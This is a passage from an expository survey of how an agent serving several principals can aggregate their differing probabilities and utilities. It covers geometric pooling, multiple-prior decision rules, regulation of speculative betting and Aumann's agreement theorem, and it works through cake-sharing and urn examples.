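The belief-neutral criterion does not rank the last pair because the cake if red is worth between 3 and 27 to Alice, depending on the belief, and the draw is worth 18. It also does not settle a variant of the pillow bet in which Bob thinks the filling is poisonous, because cutting the pillow open would benefit the public if Bob is right and be a waste if Joe is. In such cases Brunnermeier and colleagues advise the planner not to intervene. This advice is useful for a regulator, who can leave people to their own arrangements,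 but less useful for an agent that must choose one of the acts.

Sometimes people agree about an average but not about their own case. Every driver may know how often accidents happen but think they happen to other drivers. In such cases, Brunnermeier and colleagues count a belief as reasonable only if it fits the agreed average, which lets the criterion support compulsory seat belts. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) builds on their approach and studies how a planner who fears that people's beliefs are wrong should choose among them.

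Billot and Qu use reasonable beliefs for a different purpose in *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs* (2021). Their *belief-proof Pareto* condition restricts unanimity to beliefs that society can consider reasonable. They prove this condition equivalent to separate aggregation by weighted averages. The colour bet also fails this test, since no single belief makes it better than the split for both.

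### Combining beliefs that change

An agent that averages beliefs has trouble when it learns something. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) shows this with another version of the duel, between Smith and Jones. Either Smith is stronger and would win, Jones is stronger and would win, or they are equally strong and Jones would win because he has a better weapon.

| | Smith is stronger | Jones is stronger | Jones has a better weapon |
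|---|---|---|---|
| Smith's probabilities | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Jones's probabilities | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Everyone then learns that Jones does not have a better weapon. If the agent updates the average by Bayes' rule, its probability that Smith would win becomes 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83. If the gentlemen update before the agent averages, the probability that Smith would win becomes 0.85/0.9 ≈ 0.94 for Smith and 0.15/0.3 = 0.5 for Jones, and the average is 0.72.

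The difference can change what the agent does. In this version Jones does not mind dying, and the agent's averaged utilities are 0.5 if Smith wins and −2 if Jones wins. If the agent gives Smith a 0.83 probability of winning, it values the duel at about 0.08. If it gives him 0.72, it values the duel at about −0.19. An agent that re-averages its principals' opinions each day may therefore abandon a plan just because it receives news that the plan allowed for.

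The two results differ because Smith gave the news a probability of 90% and Jones gave it only 30%. Updating their average by Bayes' rule therefore gives Smith's opinion three times as much weight as Jones's, and the result is ¾ × 0.94 + ¼ × 0.5 ≈ 0.83. Critch's theorem requires the same shift in the weights on the principals' interests. An agent that kept a record of past forecasts could use it to adjust the average. But Dietrich considers rules that depend only on the principals' current preferences, and under such rules a weighted average is consistent with Bayes' rule only if it copies one person's beliefs.

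A *geometric* average solves the problem. The agent multiplies the principals' probabilities for each state, after raising each to a power, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p₀(s) = c × p₁(s)^b₁ × … × pₙ(s)^bₙ

The powers b₁ to bₙ are nonnegative and add up to 1. With equal powers, the agent's probability that Smith would win becomes 0.80 after the news, whether it updates before or after combining. News that rules out a state leaves the ratios between the other probabilities unchanged, and the geometric average depends only on those ratios.

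Dietrich proves that three requirements lead to this rule. The agent must update by Bayes' rule when everyone learns the same thing. Small changes in the principals' preferences must not make the agent's preferences jump. And when the principals agree about the probability of every event, the agent must be indifferent whenever they all are. If the principals' values stay the same, the rules that meet these requirements are exactly those that combine beliefs geometrically and utilities by a weighted sum. The theorem does not hold when there are only two states, because any news then settles which one is true, so the first requirement does not constrain how the agent combined the beliefs beforehand. An agent for Alice and Bob can still use the geometric rule. With equal powers and weights, it gives red a 50% chance and splits the cake.

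This Pareto requirement is weaker than the restricted one because Dietrich thinks that even agreement about odds can be spurious. Suppose everyone expects Brexit to harm the British economy. Some think that government advisers predicted harm and were right. Others think that the advisers predicted no harm and were wrong. Their shared forecast depends on opposed beliefs, just as the gentlemen's agreement to fight does. (Private information causes a related problem.)

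Geometric averaging also has weaknesses. If any principal with power above zero considers a state impossible, the agent must too. The result can also depend on how finely the agent divides the states. For example, the robot might distinguish light green cakes from dark green ones, with Alice giving them probabilities of 1% and 9%, and Bob giving them 81% and 9%. Their probabilities for red are unchanged, but the square roots of the products are now 0.3 for red and 0.09 for each shade of green, so the robot's probability of red rises from 50% to 0.3/0.48 = 62.5%. If it had been undecided between giving Alice the cake if it is red and giving Bob the cake if it is green, it would now favour the first option.

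An ordinary average would stay at 50%. Dietrich replies that an ideally rational agent would already have distinguished every relevant state, and that real people also change their opinions when they start to think about finer possibilities. *Support for Geometric Pooling* gives another argument for his rule. It considers people who start with the same beliefs and then receive private information. Under certain assumptions, combining their opinions geometrically is equivalent to updating on those opinions as evidence.

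### Settling the values and leaving the beliefs open

In *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, Pivato and Tchouante (2024) doubt that one theorem should determine both the agent's beliefs and its values. How likely something is depends on evidence, while the weight each person's interests deserve is an ethical question. Different ways of combining beliefs suit different situations, so Pivato and Tchouante look for a Pareto condition that determines only the agent's values.

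Their method relies on events that people with very different beliefs consider about equally likely. Suppose Alice thinks the cake weighs about one kilogram and Bob thinks it weighs about two. They disagree about the first digit, but if each spreads their probability smoothly over the possible weights, both will think there is a nearly 50% chance that the ninth decimal digit is even. The later the digit, the closer their probabilities will be. Henri Poincaré used this idea in 1912 to explain why people can agree about the odds of a roulette wheel without knowing exactly how it works.

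A robot can use such digits in place of a coin toss. Pivato and Tchouante require that if all the principals prefer one plan to another whenever the plans use a late enough digit, the agent must not have the opposite preference. As long as there are two lotteries that everyone ranks in the same strict order, an agent meets this requirement if and only if its utility function is a weighted sum of the principals' utility functions, with no negative weights. People's preferences between bets on very late digits don't show what they believe about the cake's colour, or even its weight, so the requirement does not limit the agent's beliefs.

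A separate condition can determine the robot's beliefs. It applies only to acts with two possible outcomes that everyone ranks in the same order. If Alice, Bob and the robot all prefer a chocolate cake to a plain one, they can disagree about acts that lead to one or the other only because they disagree about the odds. An agent that respects unanimity about these acts must use a weighted average of the principals' probabilities. A designer can adopt either condition without the other. Neither requires the robot to make the colour bet, and a robot that weights Alice and Bob equally will split the cake whatever it believes about the colour.

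### Does betting harm the bettors?

The dispute about the colour bet also matters for financial regulation, because differences in belief motivate many trades. In an example from Gilboa and colleagues, Ann and Bill have a dollar each. Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and Bill thinks the chance is one third. If they bet their dollars on it, each expects to have $1.33. Mathematically, the bet is the same as a swap between someone who prefers apples and someone who prefers bananas, except that Ann's and Bill's estimates cannot both be right, while both people swapping fruit can be right to want the trade.

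Some trades between people who disagree are insurance against risk they already face, not speculation that creates new risk. Crès and Tvede (2018), in *Regulation of trades based on differences in beliefs*, add two people, Cai and Djal, who disagree about the oil price just as Ann and Bill do. Cai will have $2 if the price is high and 10 cents if it is low, and Djal's situation is the reverse. If whoever turns out richer gives the other $1, both will have at least $1 whatever happens. They would want this arrangement even if they swapped beliefs.

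Whether the new risk is harmful depends on the bettors' utilities. Ann and Bill value every dollar equally, so their bet only moves money from one to the other. Most people lose more from a fall in income than they gain from an equal rise. Brunnermeier and colleagues show that when such people start with a guaranteed income, betting on their differing beliefs lowers their total expected utility under every reasonable belief. The same applies to the cake, because half a cake is worth more than half as much as a whole one. Stout (2012) argues that trading driven by disagreement can be a market failure that predictably causes economic losses. But in one model by Brunnermeier and colleagues, speculation also has a benefit, because it gives traders a reason to gather information that helps others insure themselves.

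The legal scholar Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl proposed a public agency that would approve a new financial product only if people were likely to use it more for insurance than for gambling. In *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading*, Duffie (2014) raises three objections to such policies. The most basic is that the traders are consenting adults. If two people know they disagree and want to bet anyway, he sees no good reason to stop them unless the bet harms third parties. He is also open to exceptions for gambling addiction.

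Brunnermeier and colleagues reply that each bettor, by their own beliefs, does harm the other. Alice believes that choosing the colour bet over the split gains her 7 and costs Bob 17. Bob believes the same with the roles reversed. But Bob knows what Alice believes and still wants the bet, so it is hard to see why her opinion of his prospects should override his own. The reply is stronger when the bettors are using other people's money. Gilboa and colleagues would be troubled if two pension funds made a trade that failed the no-betting test, because employees could lose their savings. Nehring's distinction between investors and trustees supports treating bets with other people's money differently from bets with one's own.

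Duffie also asks why a regulator should treat beliefs differently from tastes, since he regards both as personal. A regulator cannot distinguish the two by choices alone if utilities may vary with the state. A ban would therefore apply to someone whose choices exactly fit the pattern of differing beliefs, but not to someone whose choices depart from it very slightly. Gilboa and colleagues see a difference, because people argue about probabilities and try to change one another's minds, whereas a taste cannot be mistaken. Brunnermeier and colleagues suggest asking the bettors why they want to bet. Both replies need evidence beyond choices.

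Duffie's remaining objection is that speculation is hard to identify in practice. A trader who is betting that prices will fall may make exactly the same trade as one who has no unusual opinions but wants to insure something they already own against a fall. Dealers who briefly hold assets to help clients buy and sell are also hard to distinguish from speculators, and on an anonymous exchange the regulator may not know who is trading with whom.

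The no-betting test avoids part of this problem because it does not require the regulator to know anyone's beliefs. Gilboa and colleagues imagine a regulator who specifies how much risk a pension fund should tolerate, then asks the fund and its trading partner for a single belief under which both would gain from the trade. But the regulator still needs an honest account of what each already owns. Trading patterns sometimes suggest that people hold mistaken beliefs. For example, Brunnermeier and colleagues cite evidence that people invest heavily in companies close to their own line of work and tend to lose money on these investments. Someone seeking insurance would do the opposite, and someone with inside knowledge should make money, so mistaken beliefs are a plausible explanation.

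Crès and Tvede raise a different difficulty. A regulator who bans bets may have to be inconsistent. Ann and Cai have the same beliefs, and so do Bill and Djal. Suppose Ann insures Cai, and Bill insures Djal. A regulator should allow both deals, since neither depends on a disagreement, and should presumably still allow them if all four people submit them together. But the four people then end up with exactly what they would have if Ann had bet with Bill and Cai had insured Djal. If the regulator must also allow each part of an approved package on its own, it must allow Ann's bet with Bill. Crès and Tvede prove that the only policy that meets all three requirements is to allow every trade the participants want.

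The no-betting criterion violates the requirement about combining deals, but its defenders can give a reason. When Ann and Cai are alone, Cai can get insurance only if Ann takes on the risk. With all four together, Cai and Djal can insure each other, so Ann and Bill don't need to take any risk. Combining the deals makes a better arrangement possible, so a regulator can approve each deal on its own and still object to the package.

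## Letting the agent hold several beliefs at once

The belief-neutral criterion tests an act under many beliefs without choosing among them, and an agent can treat its own beliefs the same way. If the robot has no evidence of its own about the cake's colour, it can hardly justify any particular figure between Bob's 10% and Alice's 90%, so it might take the whole range seriously. It would then have many probability distributions but still one stable utility function. This flexibility helps the robot respect unanimous preferences when the principals are themselves unsure, but it does little when they are as definite as Alice and Bob.

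### Better under every prior

A *prior* is a person's probability distribution before seeing further evidence. *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley 2002, first circulated in 1986) describes people who hold a set of priors. They prefer one act to another only if its expected utility is higher under every prior in the set. The theory keeps most of the usual axioms but drops *completeness*, the assumption that a person can rank any two acts. Bewley wanted to explain why people often disagree but seldom bet. In his theory, two people will bet on an event only if one person's lowest probability for it is above the other's highest.

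The table applies this rule to a robot that weights Alice and Bob equally and accepts every chance of red from 10% to 90%. In the third and fourth plans, the robot throws the cake away if it is the other colour.

| Plan | Total if red has a 10% chance | Total if red has a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Split the cake | 40 | 40 |
| Colour bet | 30 | 30 |
| Alice's plan: she gets the cake if it is red | 3 | 27 |
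| Bob's plan: he gets the cake if it is green | 27 | 3 |
| Alice gets the cake with a 60% chance | 18 | 18 |

Each total changes at a steady rate between the two columns, so comparing the totals in those columns is enough. The split beats every other plan, and the colour bet beats the last three plans. The robot cannot rank those three against one another.

Another approach is to rank acts by their lowest expected utility under any prior in the set. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for this rule in 1989. A robot that follows it can rank every pair of acts. It scores the 60% chance at 18 and Alice's plan at 3, so it chooses the 60% chance. It would even choose an 11% chance of cake for Alice, which scores 3.3, over her plan, although she thinks the plan has a 90% chance of getting her the cake.

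The worst-case rule also favours hedging. The robot scores Alice's plan and Bob's plan at 3 each. If it tosses a fair coin to choose between them, someone has a 50% chance of cake whatever the colour, so the coin toss scores 15. An agent with a single prior would never rank a coin toss between two acts above both acts.

### Where the principals' beliefs overlap

Principals can hold sets of priors too. In *Robust Social Decisions*, Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016) imagine the European Commission judging a climate policy for the French and British governments. The French think the chance of at least 4°C of warming under the policy is between 10% and 50%, and the British think it is between 40% and 60%. Suppose the Commission must prefer one policy to another whenever each government does under every prior in its set. If the Commission gives both governments weight, it may use only probabilities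 between 40% and 50%, the range both governments consider plausible.

The cake example shows why. Suppose Alice's priors for red range from 50% to 90%, and Bob's from 10% to 60%. If the robot's priors included 45%, it might have to choose between giving Alice the cake if it is red and giving her a 48% chance of it by a random draw. Alice prefers the first under all her priors, and Bob has nothing at stake, but the robot would not prefer it under the 45% prior. The robot's priors must therefore all be in Alice's set and, by the same reasoning, in Bob's, which leaves 50% to 60%.

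With these wider sets, Alice and Bob no longer agree on the colour bet. It is worth between 15 and 27 to Alice and between 12 and 27 to Bob, so neither prefers it to the split under every prior. More generally, if the principals' sets share a prior, any act they all prefer is better for each of them under that prior, and so it passes the no-betting test. The robot can therefore respect their unanimous preferences.

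With Alice at exactly 90% and Bob at exactly 10%, their beliefs don't overlap, and one of them must get zero weight. Danan and colleagues also show that if every principal has a single prior and the usual independence condition holds, an agent that respects their unanimity must also have a single prior. So letting the robot hold a set of priors doesn't help in the original example.

The rule also favors whoever is more certain. Suppose Alice insists on a 90% chance, while Bob becomes more open-minded and accepts any chance from 10% to 90%. The only prior they both accept is Alice's, so a robot that gives them both weight must use it, and Bob's open-mindedness gives Alice control over what the robot believes.

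### Agreement between people with the same values

When the principals' sets do not overlap, Danan and colleagues use a weaker principle that applies only to acts whose outcomes all the principals value in the same way, apart from the choice of units. For example, Alice and Bob both value an even split at 20 and throwing the cake away at 0. Suppose one plan splits the cake if it is red and throws it away otherwise, while a second uses a random draw that gives a 9% chance of a split and otherwise throws the cake away. The first plan is worth 18 to Alice and 2 to Bob, and the second is worth 1.8 to each. Both prefer the first plan, so the robot must prefer it under every prior in its set, which means that no prior in the set can put the chance of red below 9%. Draws with chances closer to 10% raise this limit to 10%, and similar comparisons exclude priors that put the chance of red above 90%.

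In general, the agent's utility must be a weighted sum of the principals' utilities, and each of its priors must be a weighted average of priors they hold. The agent may use any number of these averages. The robot could use 50% alone, 90% alone or the whole range from 10% to 90%. The belief-neutral criterion is the case in which each principal has a single prior and the agent uses every average. For the climate policy, the Commission could use anything from 10% to 60%, even if the French narrowed their range to between 10% and 30%.

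The principle does not apply to the colour bet, because Alice and Bob have opposite preferences over its outcomes. It does not protect Alice in her own affairs either, since Bob does not share her interest in whether she gets cake.

*Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (Alon and Gayer, 2016) reaches a similar result for an agent that ranks acts by their worst case and principals who each have a single prior. According to Danan and colleagues, the theorem characterizes a condition on acts that every principal would prefer under each of the others' beliefs as well as their own. The agent again maximizes a weighted average of the principals' utilities, and its set of priors contains only weighted averages of theirs. Its uncertainty about which prior to use therefore comes entirely from their disagreement. If Alice and Bob both gave red a 70% chance, the robot would too.

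### When some beliefs are more plausible than others

A set of priors either includes a probability or excludes it, but real doubts are usually more gradual. Nakamura shows that gradual doubts make compromise harder, though one might expect them to make it easier.

His principals attach a penalty c(p) to each probability distribution p. The penalty is zero for the distributions that they find most plausible, and it is larger for less plausible ones. A principal considers act *f* at least as good as act *g* if, for every p,

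expected utility of *f* under p + c(p) ≥ expected utility of *g* under p

*f* can therefore be worse than *g* under an implausible distribution, as long as the shortfall is no larger than the penalty. An ordinary set of priors is the special case in which every penalty is either zero or infinite.

Suppose that the principals' utilities are independent and that the agent, which also uses penalties, respects every unanimous preference. Nakamura proves that its utility function is a weighted sum of theirs, with no negative weights, and that for every distribution p and every principal i

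c₀(p) ≥ aᵢcᵢ(p)

Here c₀ is the agent's penalty and aᵢ is principal i's weight. The agent must find at least one distribution most plausible, and its penalty there is zero. The inequality then makes the penalty at that distribution zero for every principal with positive weight. So if no distribution is most plausible to all the principals, at least one of them gets zero weight.

The proof relies on the geometric fact that a flat surface can separate a convex region from a point outside it. Suppose the agent's penalty for some distribution is less than Alice's penalty multiplied by her weight. If we plot Alice's weighted penalty as a height above each distribution, the region on or above this surface is convex and the agent's point is below it, so a flat surface fits between them. An act's expected utility also forms a flat surface when plotted against the probabilities, so we can use the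 separating surface to construct an act that affects only Alice, and compare it with a fixed outcome. Alice considers the act at least as good as the fixed outcome, because her penalties offset any shortfall in expected utility, and everyone else is indifferent. But at the chosen distribution the agent's smaller penalty does not offset the shortfall, so the agent disagrees with a unanimous judgement.

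Near-agreement is not enough, as a numerical example shows. Suppose Alice finds a 55% chance of red most plausible and gives any other chance p a penalty of 100(p − 0.55)². Bob finds 45% most plausible, and his penalty is 100(p − 0.45)². Neither rules out any chance of red. Alice compares getting the cake if the outcome is red with a 52% chance of getting it by a random draw. If red had a 40% chance, the first plan would be worse by 30 × 0.12 = 3.6. This exceeds her penalty for that belief, which is 2.25, so she does not judge the first plan to be at least as good as the second.

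Now suppose the robot has only a 1% chance of carrying out whichever plan it chooses, and otherwise throws the cake away. The shortfall becomes 0.036, but the penalty is still 2.25. Similar calculations for other beliefs show that Alice now prefers the first plan. Bob likewise would rather get the cake if it is green than take a 52% draw. To follow both of them in their own affairs, the robot would have to give red and green each at least a 52% chance under its most plausible belief.

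When the stakes are small enough, people with penalties like these act as if they had a single belief, so the original impossibility result applies again. The practical loss may be small, as with single beliefs that differ only slightly. Under the belief she finds most plausible, Alice would lose only 0.009 if the robot chose the draw.

Nakamura also shows that, as with single beliefs, the conflict arises even without bets between the principals, as long as the agent follows their unanimous preferences about certain outcomes and defers to each of them in their own affairs. Restricting unanimity to people with the same values does not easily avoid the conflict here, because the penalties are measured in units of utility and so cannot be combined separately from the principals' values. Nakamura leaves open whether some other reasonable restriction would work.

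### Respecting people who reserve judgement

A person with several priors may decline to rank two acts, and an agent could treat this as information. In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, Leo Kurata and Kensei Nakamura propose that if no principal considers one act at least as good as another, the agent should not either.

They illustrate the difficulty with two politicians considering a reform. The status quo is worth 0 to both. In one state the reform is worth 30 to the first politician and −70 to the second, and in the other state the figures are reversed. Both accept every probability from 20% to 80% for each state. If the state that suits a politician has an 80% chance, the reform is worth 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = 10 to them. So neither considers the status quo at least as good as the reform, and the proposed principle does not allow the agent to do so either. But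 the reform is worth a total of −40 in both states, so an agent that weights the politicians equally prefers the status quo under every possible belief.

The politicians have the same set of priors, but their unanimity is spurious because each relies on a different end of the set. Kurata and Nakamura prove that, if the principals' utilities are independent, an agent that obeys the principle can give weight to more than one principal only if those principals all have the same single prior. If they share a set of several priors, the agent must adopt one principal's values and ignore everyone else's.

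The principle is more useful when it applies only to people with the same values. It then requires that, for any choice of one prior from each principal's set, the agent's set contain some weighted average of those priors. In particular, the agent's set must contain every prior that all the principals share. The European Commission would have to include every chance from 40% to 50%, whereas the weaker principle of Danan and colleagues would let it rely on 10% alone, a figure that the British reject. Oddly, if the French narrowed their range to between 10% and 30%, leaving the two governments with no shared prior, the Commission could satisfy the stronger principle with a single figure such as 35%.

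*Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) applies the unrestricted principle to people who know the odds but are unsure of their own values. The principle causes no such conflict there, because the agent can hold several utility functions and weight the principals differently in each, whereas an agent with only one must use the same weights throughout.

### A planner who distrusts every belief

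Florian Mudekereza's *Robust Social Planning* considers a planner who fears that all the principals' beliefs are wrong. One motivating example is a policymaker who hears experts give conflicting forecasts about the effects of artificial intelligence. The planner scores each policy as if an adversary could choose the probabilities that make it look worst. The adversary can choose probabilities outside the planner's set of priors, but incurs a penalty that grows with their distance from the set.

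The planner can choose any set of averages of the principals' priors, and she picks the set that gives the best available policy the highest score. Mudekereza proves that she always ends up with just one principal's prior, never a compromise. Suppose the robot must choose between Alice's plan and Bob's plan. Before the adversary intervenes, each plan scores 15 under the average belief, which gives red a 50% chance, but under either principal's belief one of the plans scores 27. The adversary lowers these scores, but the best plan still scores higher under either principal's belief than under the average.

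This is a strange way to guard against error, because the planner is cautious about each policy but picks her beliefs by how good they make her prospects look. A third person who was 99% sure that the cake was green would raise the score of Bob's plan to 29.7, so the planner would adopt that person's belief even without evidence for it.

Mudekereza can recover an average in a special case. Each principal has a best guess and accepts every belief within a certain distance of it. If the distance is the same for everyone and just large enough for them to have one accepted belief in common, a planner who respects all their shared preferences must use that belief, which is a weighted average of their best guesses. For Alice and Bob it would be 50%. If the distance were slightly shorter, they would have no accepted belief in common and the planner would have to ignore one of them, so the compromise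 depends on their being unsure by exactly the amount that leaves one shared belief.

### Choosing when acts are unranked

A robot that must choose between Alice's plan and Bob's cannot do so by requiring one to be better under every prior. Bewley admits this indeterminacy may be a defect, but he suspects it is also a real feature of how people decide. He adds an assumption of *inertia*, under which a person keeps the status quo unless an alternative is better under every prior.

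Inertia prevents a familiar form of exploitation. Suppose Alice has a 60% chance of cake. A robot that chose arbitrarily between unranked acts might exchange this chance for Alice's plan, and then exchange her plan for a 55% chance. The robot cannot rank the two acts in either exchange, but it ends up with an act that is worse than the original under every prior. A robot with inertia would refuse the first exchange.

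But inertia gives power to whoever sets the status quo. If the robot starts with Alice's plan, Bob cannot get it to switch to his, and the reverse is true if it starts with Bob's. If the status quo is to throw the cake away, both plans are improvements, and inertia does not determine which one the robot follows. Bewley describes inertia as compatible with rationality, not as required by it.

Danan and colleagues suggest that an agent can settle the remaining cases by deciding how cautious to be:

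value of an act = α × (its lowest expected utility) + (1 − α) × (its highest expected utility)

When α is 1, this is the worst-case rule. The robot values Alice's plan at 27 − 24α, so it prefers her plan to the 60% chance if α is below 0.375. They prove that almost any consistent way of completing the ranking fits this formula, if α may differ from act to act. The principals therefore have α to bargain over as well as their weights. If α were the same for Alice's plan and Bob's, it would not settle the choice between them, because the two plans have the same lowest and highest values.

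Completing the ranking can also bring back conflicts with unanimity. Suppose Alice, Bob and the robot all consider every probability of red from 10% to 90% plausible, and all rank acts by their worst-case expected value. The robot can either carry out the colour bet or hold a draw that gives Alice and Bob each a 20% chance of the cake and otherwise throws it away. Alice values the bet at only 3 because she fears that the cake is green, and Bob does because he fears that it is red. Each values the draw at 6. With equal weights, the robot values the draw at 12 and the bet at 30, because one of them is certain to get the cake under the bet. It therefore carries out the bet, even though both prefer the draw. Pivato and Tchouante cite a 2021 theorem by Hayashi in which respecting unanimity among principals who rank acts by the worst case leads to dictatorship, even though they all have the same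 beliefs.

### More principals, and worse-informed ones

If the agent must respect every unanimous preference, adding principals can only shrink its set of priors. A third government that put the chance of severe warming between 45% and 70% would narrow the Commission's range from 40–50% to 45–50%, and a fourth that put it between 5% and 20% would leave no shared prior. If the agent instead uses every average of the principals' priors, adding principals can only expand the set. With all four governments, the range would run from 5% to 70%.

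An agent that uses every average therefore becomes less decisive as it serves more people. Suppose a third principal gives red only a 1% chance. The lowest value of Alice's plan falls from 3 to 0.3, and adding a hundred people with moderate views would not raise it. The robot can rank fewer pairs of acts, so with inertia it will keep to the status quo more often. With the worst-case rule it can still act, but the most pessimistic principal about each plan will determine the value it gives that plan.

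Such a set doesn't depend on how many people hold each belief or how good their evidence is. If an expert who has tested the cake gives red a 50% chance and a crank gives it 1%, the set runs from 1% to 50%, just as it would if the crank had done the testing. Mudekereza's planner may do worse, because in some versions of his model she gives more weight to principals with smaller sets, and cranks are often very sure of their beliefs, which makes their sets small.

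The principle of Danan and colleagues does not require an agent to treat the two alike. The robot could leave out the crank's belief, or allow only averages in which that belief has a weight of at most a tenth, which would give it a range from 45.1% to 50%. But the principals' preferences among acts do not reveal which of them is the crank, so the designer also needs to know how each principal came to hold their belief before deciding whether to include it.

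## Is disagreement a sign of missing information?

How an agent should handle a disagreement may depend on its cause. Suppose Alice and Bob both gave red a 50% chance at first. Alice sent a crumb of the cake to a laboratory that is right nine times out of ten, and it reported red. Bob sent another crumb to an equally good, independent laboratory, which reported green. Alice now gives red a 90% chance and Bob gives it 10%. If they compare results, the two reports cancel out and both return to 50%. The colour bet is then worth only 15 to each, so both would rather split the cake.

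Now suppose that neither has any evidence. Alice has always expected cakes to be red, and Bob has always expected them to be green. They would learn nothing about this cake by talking to each other. An agent can end the first disagreement by pooling the evidence, after which the impossibility theorem no longer applies, but in this case there is no evidence to pool.

### Aumann's theorem

A theorem in Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) suggests that the first case is the normal one, at least among rational people. If two people start from the same prior, and their *posteriors* for an event (the probabilities they hold after seeing their evidence) are common knowledge, then those posteriors must be equal. This holds even if they have seen quite different evidence and neither reveals it.

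Suppose for contradiction that it is common knowledge that Alice's posterior for red is 90% and Bob's is 10%. Let K be everything that is common knowledge between them. Alice could have received any of several pieces of evidence compatible with K, but each would have led her to 90%, since otherwise her posterior would not be common knowledge. The probability of red given K alone is an average over these possibilities, so it is also 90%. The same reasoning about Bob's evidence gives 10%. But Alice and Bob share a prior, so they must agree on the probability of red given K, which contradicts the two different values.

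Two people can disagree even when each knows the other's posterior. Suppose a cake is equally likely to be in any of four boxes, and Alice and Bob are estimating the chance that it is in box 1 or box 4. A helper tells Alice whether it is in the first two boxes or the last two, and tells Bob only whether it is in box 4. Both know how the helper works. The cake is in box 1, so Alice's estimate is one half and Bob's is one third. Each can work out the other's estimate, yet they disagree. Their estimates are not common knowledge, because Bob thinks the cake may be in box 3, and if it were, Alice would not know whether he had ruled out box 4.

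They can reach agreement by talking. Alice can already work out Bob's estimate, but once he announces it, he can be sure she knows that he has ruled out box 4. If the cake were in box 3, she would then be certain of it, and her estimate would be zero. She announces one half instead, so Bob rules out box 3 and changes his estimate to one half as well.

Aumann expected such exchanges to continue until the estimates match. In his example, two people consider every possible bias of a coin equally likely, and each privately tosses it four times. One gets three heads and the other gets one, so they put the chance of heads on the next toss at two thirds and one third. Each could have reached the same estimate from a single toss, and neither knows how many tosses the other made, so each may at first give more weight to their own estimate. Further rounds of announcements bring the two estimates together.

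The assumption of a common prior is often called the Harsanyi doctrine, after Harsanyi, whose theorem also started from shared probabilities. He argued that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann was more cautious. He observed that people who respect each other's opinions often disagree heartily. This might count against the doctrine, but they may also suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* argues that the usual case for the doctrine shows only that rational people start from the same prior, not that they know what it is.

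### When everyone agrees and everyone is wrong

If principals have different information, even their agreement can mislead an agent. Mongin illustrates this with an urn that contains many black balls and a few white ones, say 10%. Two people each draw a ball in private and put it back. An observer who sees neither ball asks each person how likely it is that the two of them drew an even number of white balls in total, meaning zero or two.

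The total is even only if both people drew the same color. Someone who drew white knows there is a 10% chance that the other person also drew white, and someone who drew black knows there is a 90% chance that the other person also drew black. The table shows what the observer might hear.

| Balls drawn | Chance | Reports | Average report | Is the total even? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both black | 81% | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.9 | Yes |
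| One of each | 18% | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | No |
| Both white | 1% | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.1 | Yes |

If both people report 0.1, each must have drawn a white ball, so the total is certainly even. Yet every weighted average of their reports is 0.1. In every row of the table, an observer who understands the set-up can work out the answer for certain from the two reports, but averaging them discards the information needed to do so.

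The example also refutes the seemingly obvious principle that if everyone thinks one event is more likely than another, the agent should think so too. Both people think an odd total is more likely than an even one, but the observer should conclude the opposite. Mongin shows that the same problem arises for preferences. Suppose both people want the same prize and must choose between betting on odd and betting on even. Both prefer to bet on odd, but an agent that follows this shared preference is certain to lose. This is not spurious unanimity in Mongin's original sense, because the two people agree about both the prize and the probabilities.

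Unanimity no longer misleads here if the two people hear each other's reports. Each then realises that the other drew white, and both revise their estimates to 100%. Mongin conjectured that, for any fixed number of rounds of communication, unanimity would still mislead in some situations, so only unlimited communication, as in Aumann's theorem, would make it reliable.

A geometric average does better than an ordinary one here, provided that it combines complete opinions. If both balls are white, the first person gives zero probability to every case in which the first ball is black, and the second person does the same for the second ball. A geometric average keeps these zeros, so only the case with two white balls remains. In general, if people share a prior and their evidence only rules out states, a geometric average of their complete opinions equals what they would believe after pooling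 that evidence. But the states must be detailed enough to describe what each person has seen. Suppose red and green start out equally likely, two independent laboratories that are each right 80% of the time both report red, and each principal has heard from a different one. If the states are just red and green, a geometric average gives red a probability of 80%, whereas pooling the two reports gives it about 94%.

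### Private information and restricted Pareto

Pivato and Tchouante use this problem to argue against the restricted Pareto condition, under which the agent should respect unanimous preferences when the principals agree about the odds. In a version of their example, a cake is in one of four cupboards. Alice, Bob and the robot all start by giving each of the first three cupboards a 30% chance and the fourth a 10% chance. Alice then privately learns that the cake is in the first or fourth, Bob that it is in the second or fourth, and the robot that it is in the third or fourth. Each now gives the fourth cupboard a 25% chance.

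The robot has time to search either the fourth cupboard or the other three, and Alice and Bob will share whatever it finds. They agree that the other three have a 75% chance of containing the cake, so both prefer that the robot search those. The restricted condition therefore requires it to do so. But the cake must be in the fourth cupboard, and any two of Alice, Bob and the robot could work this out by comparing what they know, so a brief conversation would lead everyone to reject the required plan.

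Pivato and Tchouante add that a planner who knows the principals' beliefs well enough to apply the condition already knows enough to avoid the mistake. The planner can tell from their probabilities that Alice has ruled out the second and third cupboards and Bob the first and third. Their own condition, which uses late decimal digits as a kind of coin toss, is much less vulnerable to this mistake, since learning about the cake's location hardly changes anyone's odds for such a digit.

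A defender of the restricted condition could reply that it should apply only to priors, before anyone has private information. This preserves the theorem but makes it hard to use, because the beliefs people bring to a decision nearly always depend on private information.

An agent could instead follow unanimous preferences only when the agreement is common knowledge. This would exclude the cupboard case, because Alice and Bob would no longer agree once they had learned enough for their agreement to be common knowledge. But Chambers and Hayashi (2014), in *Preference Aggregation With Incomplete Information*, proved that even this weak form of the Pareto principle, combined with a monotonicity condition, requires the principals to have a common prior over the smallest event that is common knowledge. Communication can prevent mistakes that come from private information, but the original conflict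 remains if the priors differ.

### Where different priors come from

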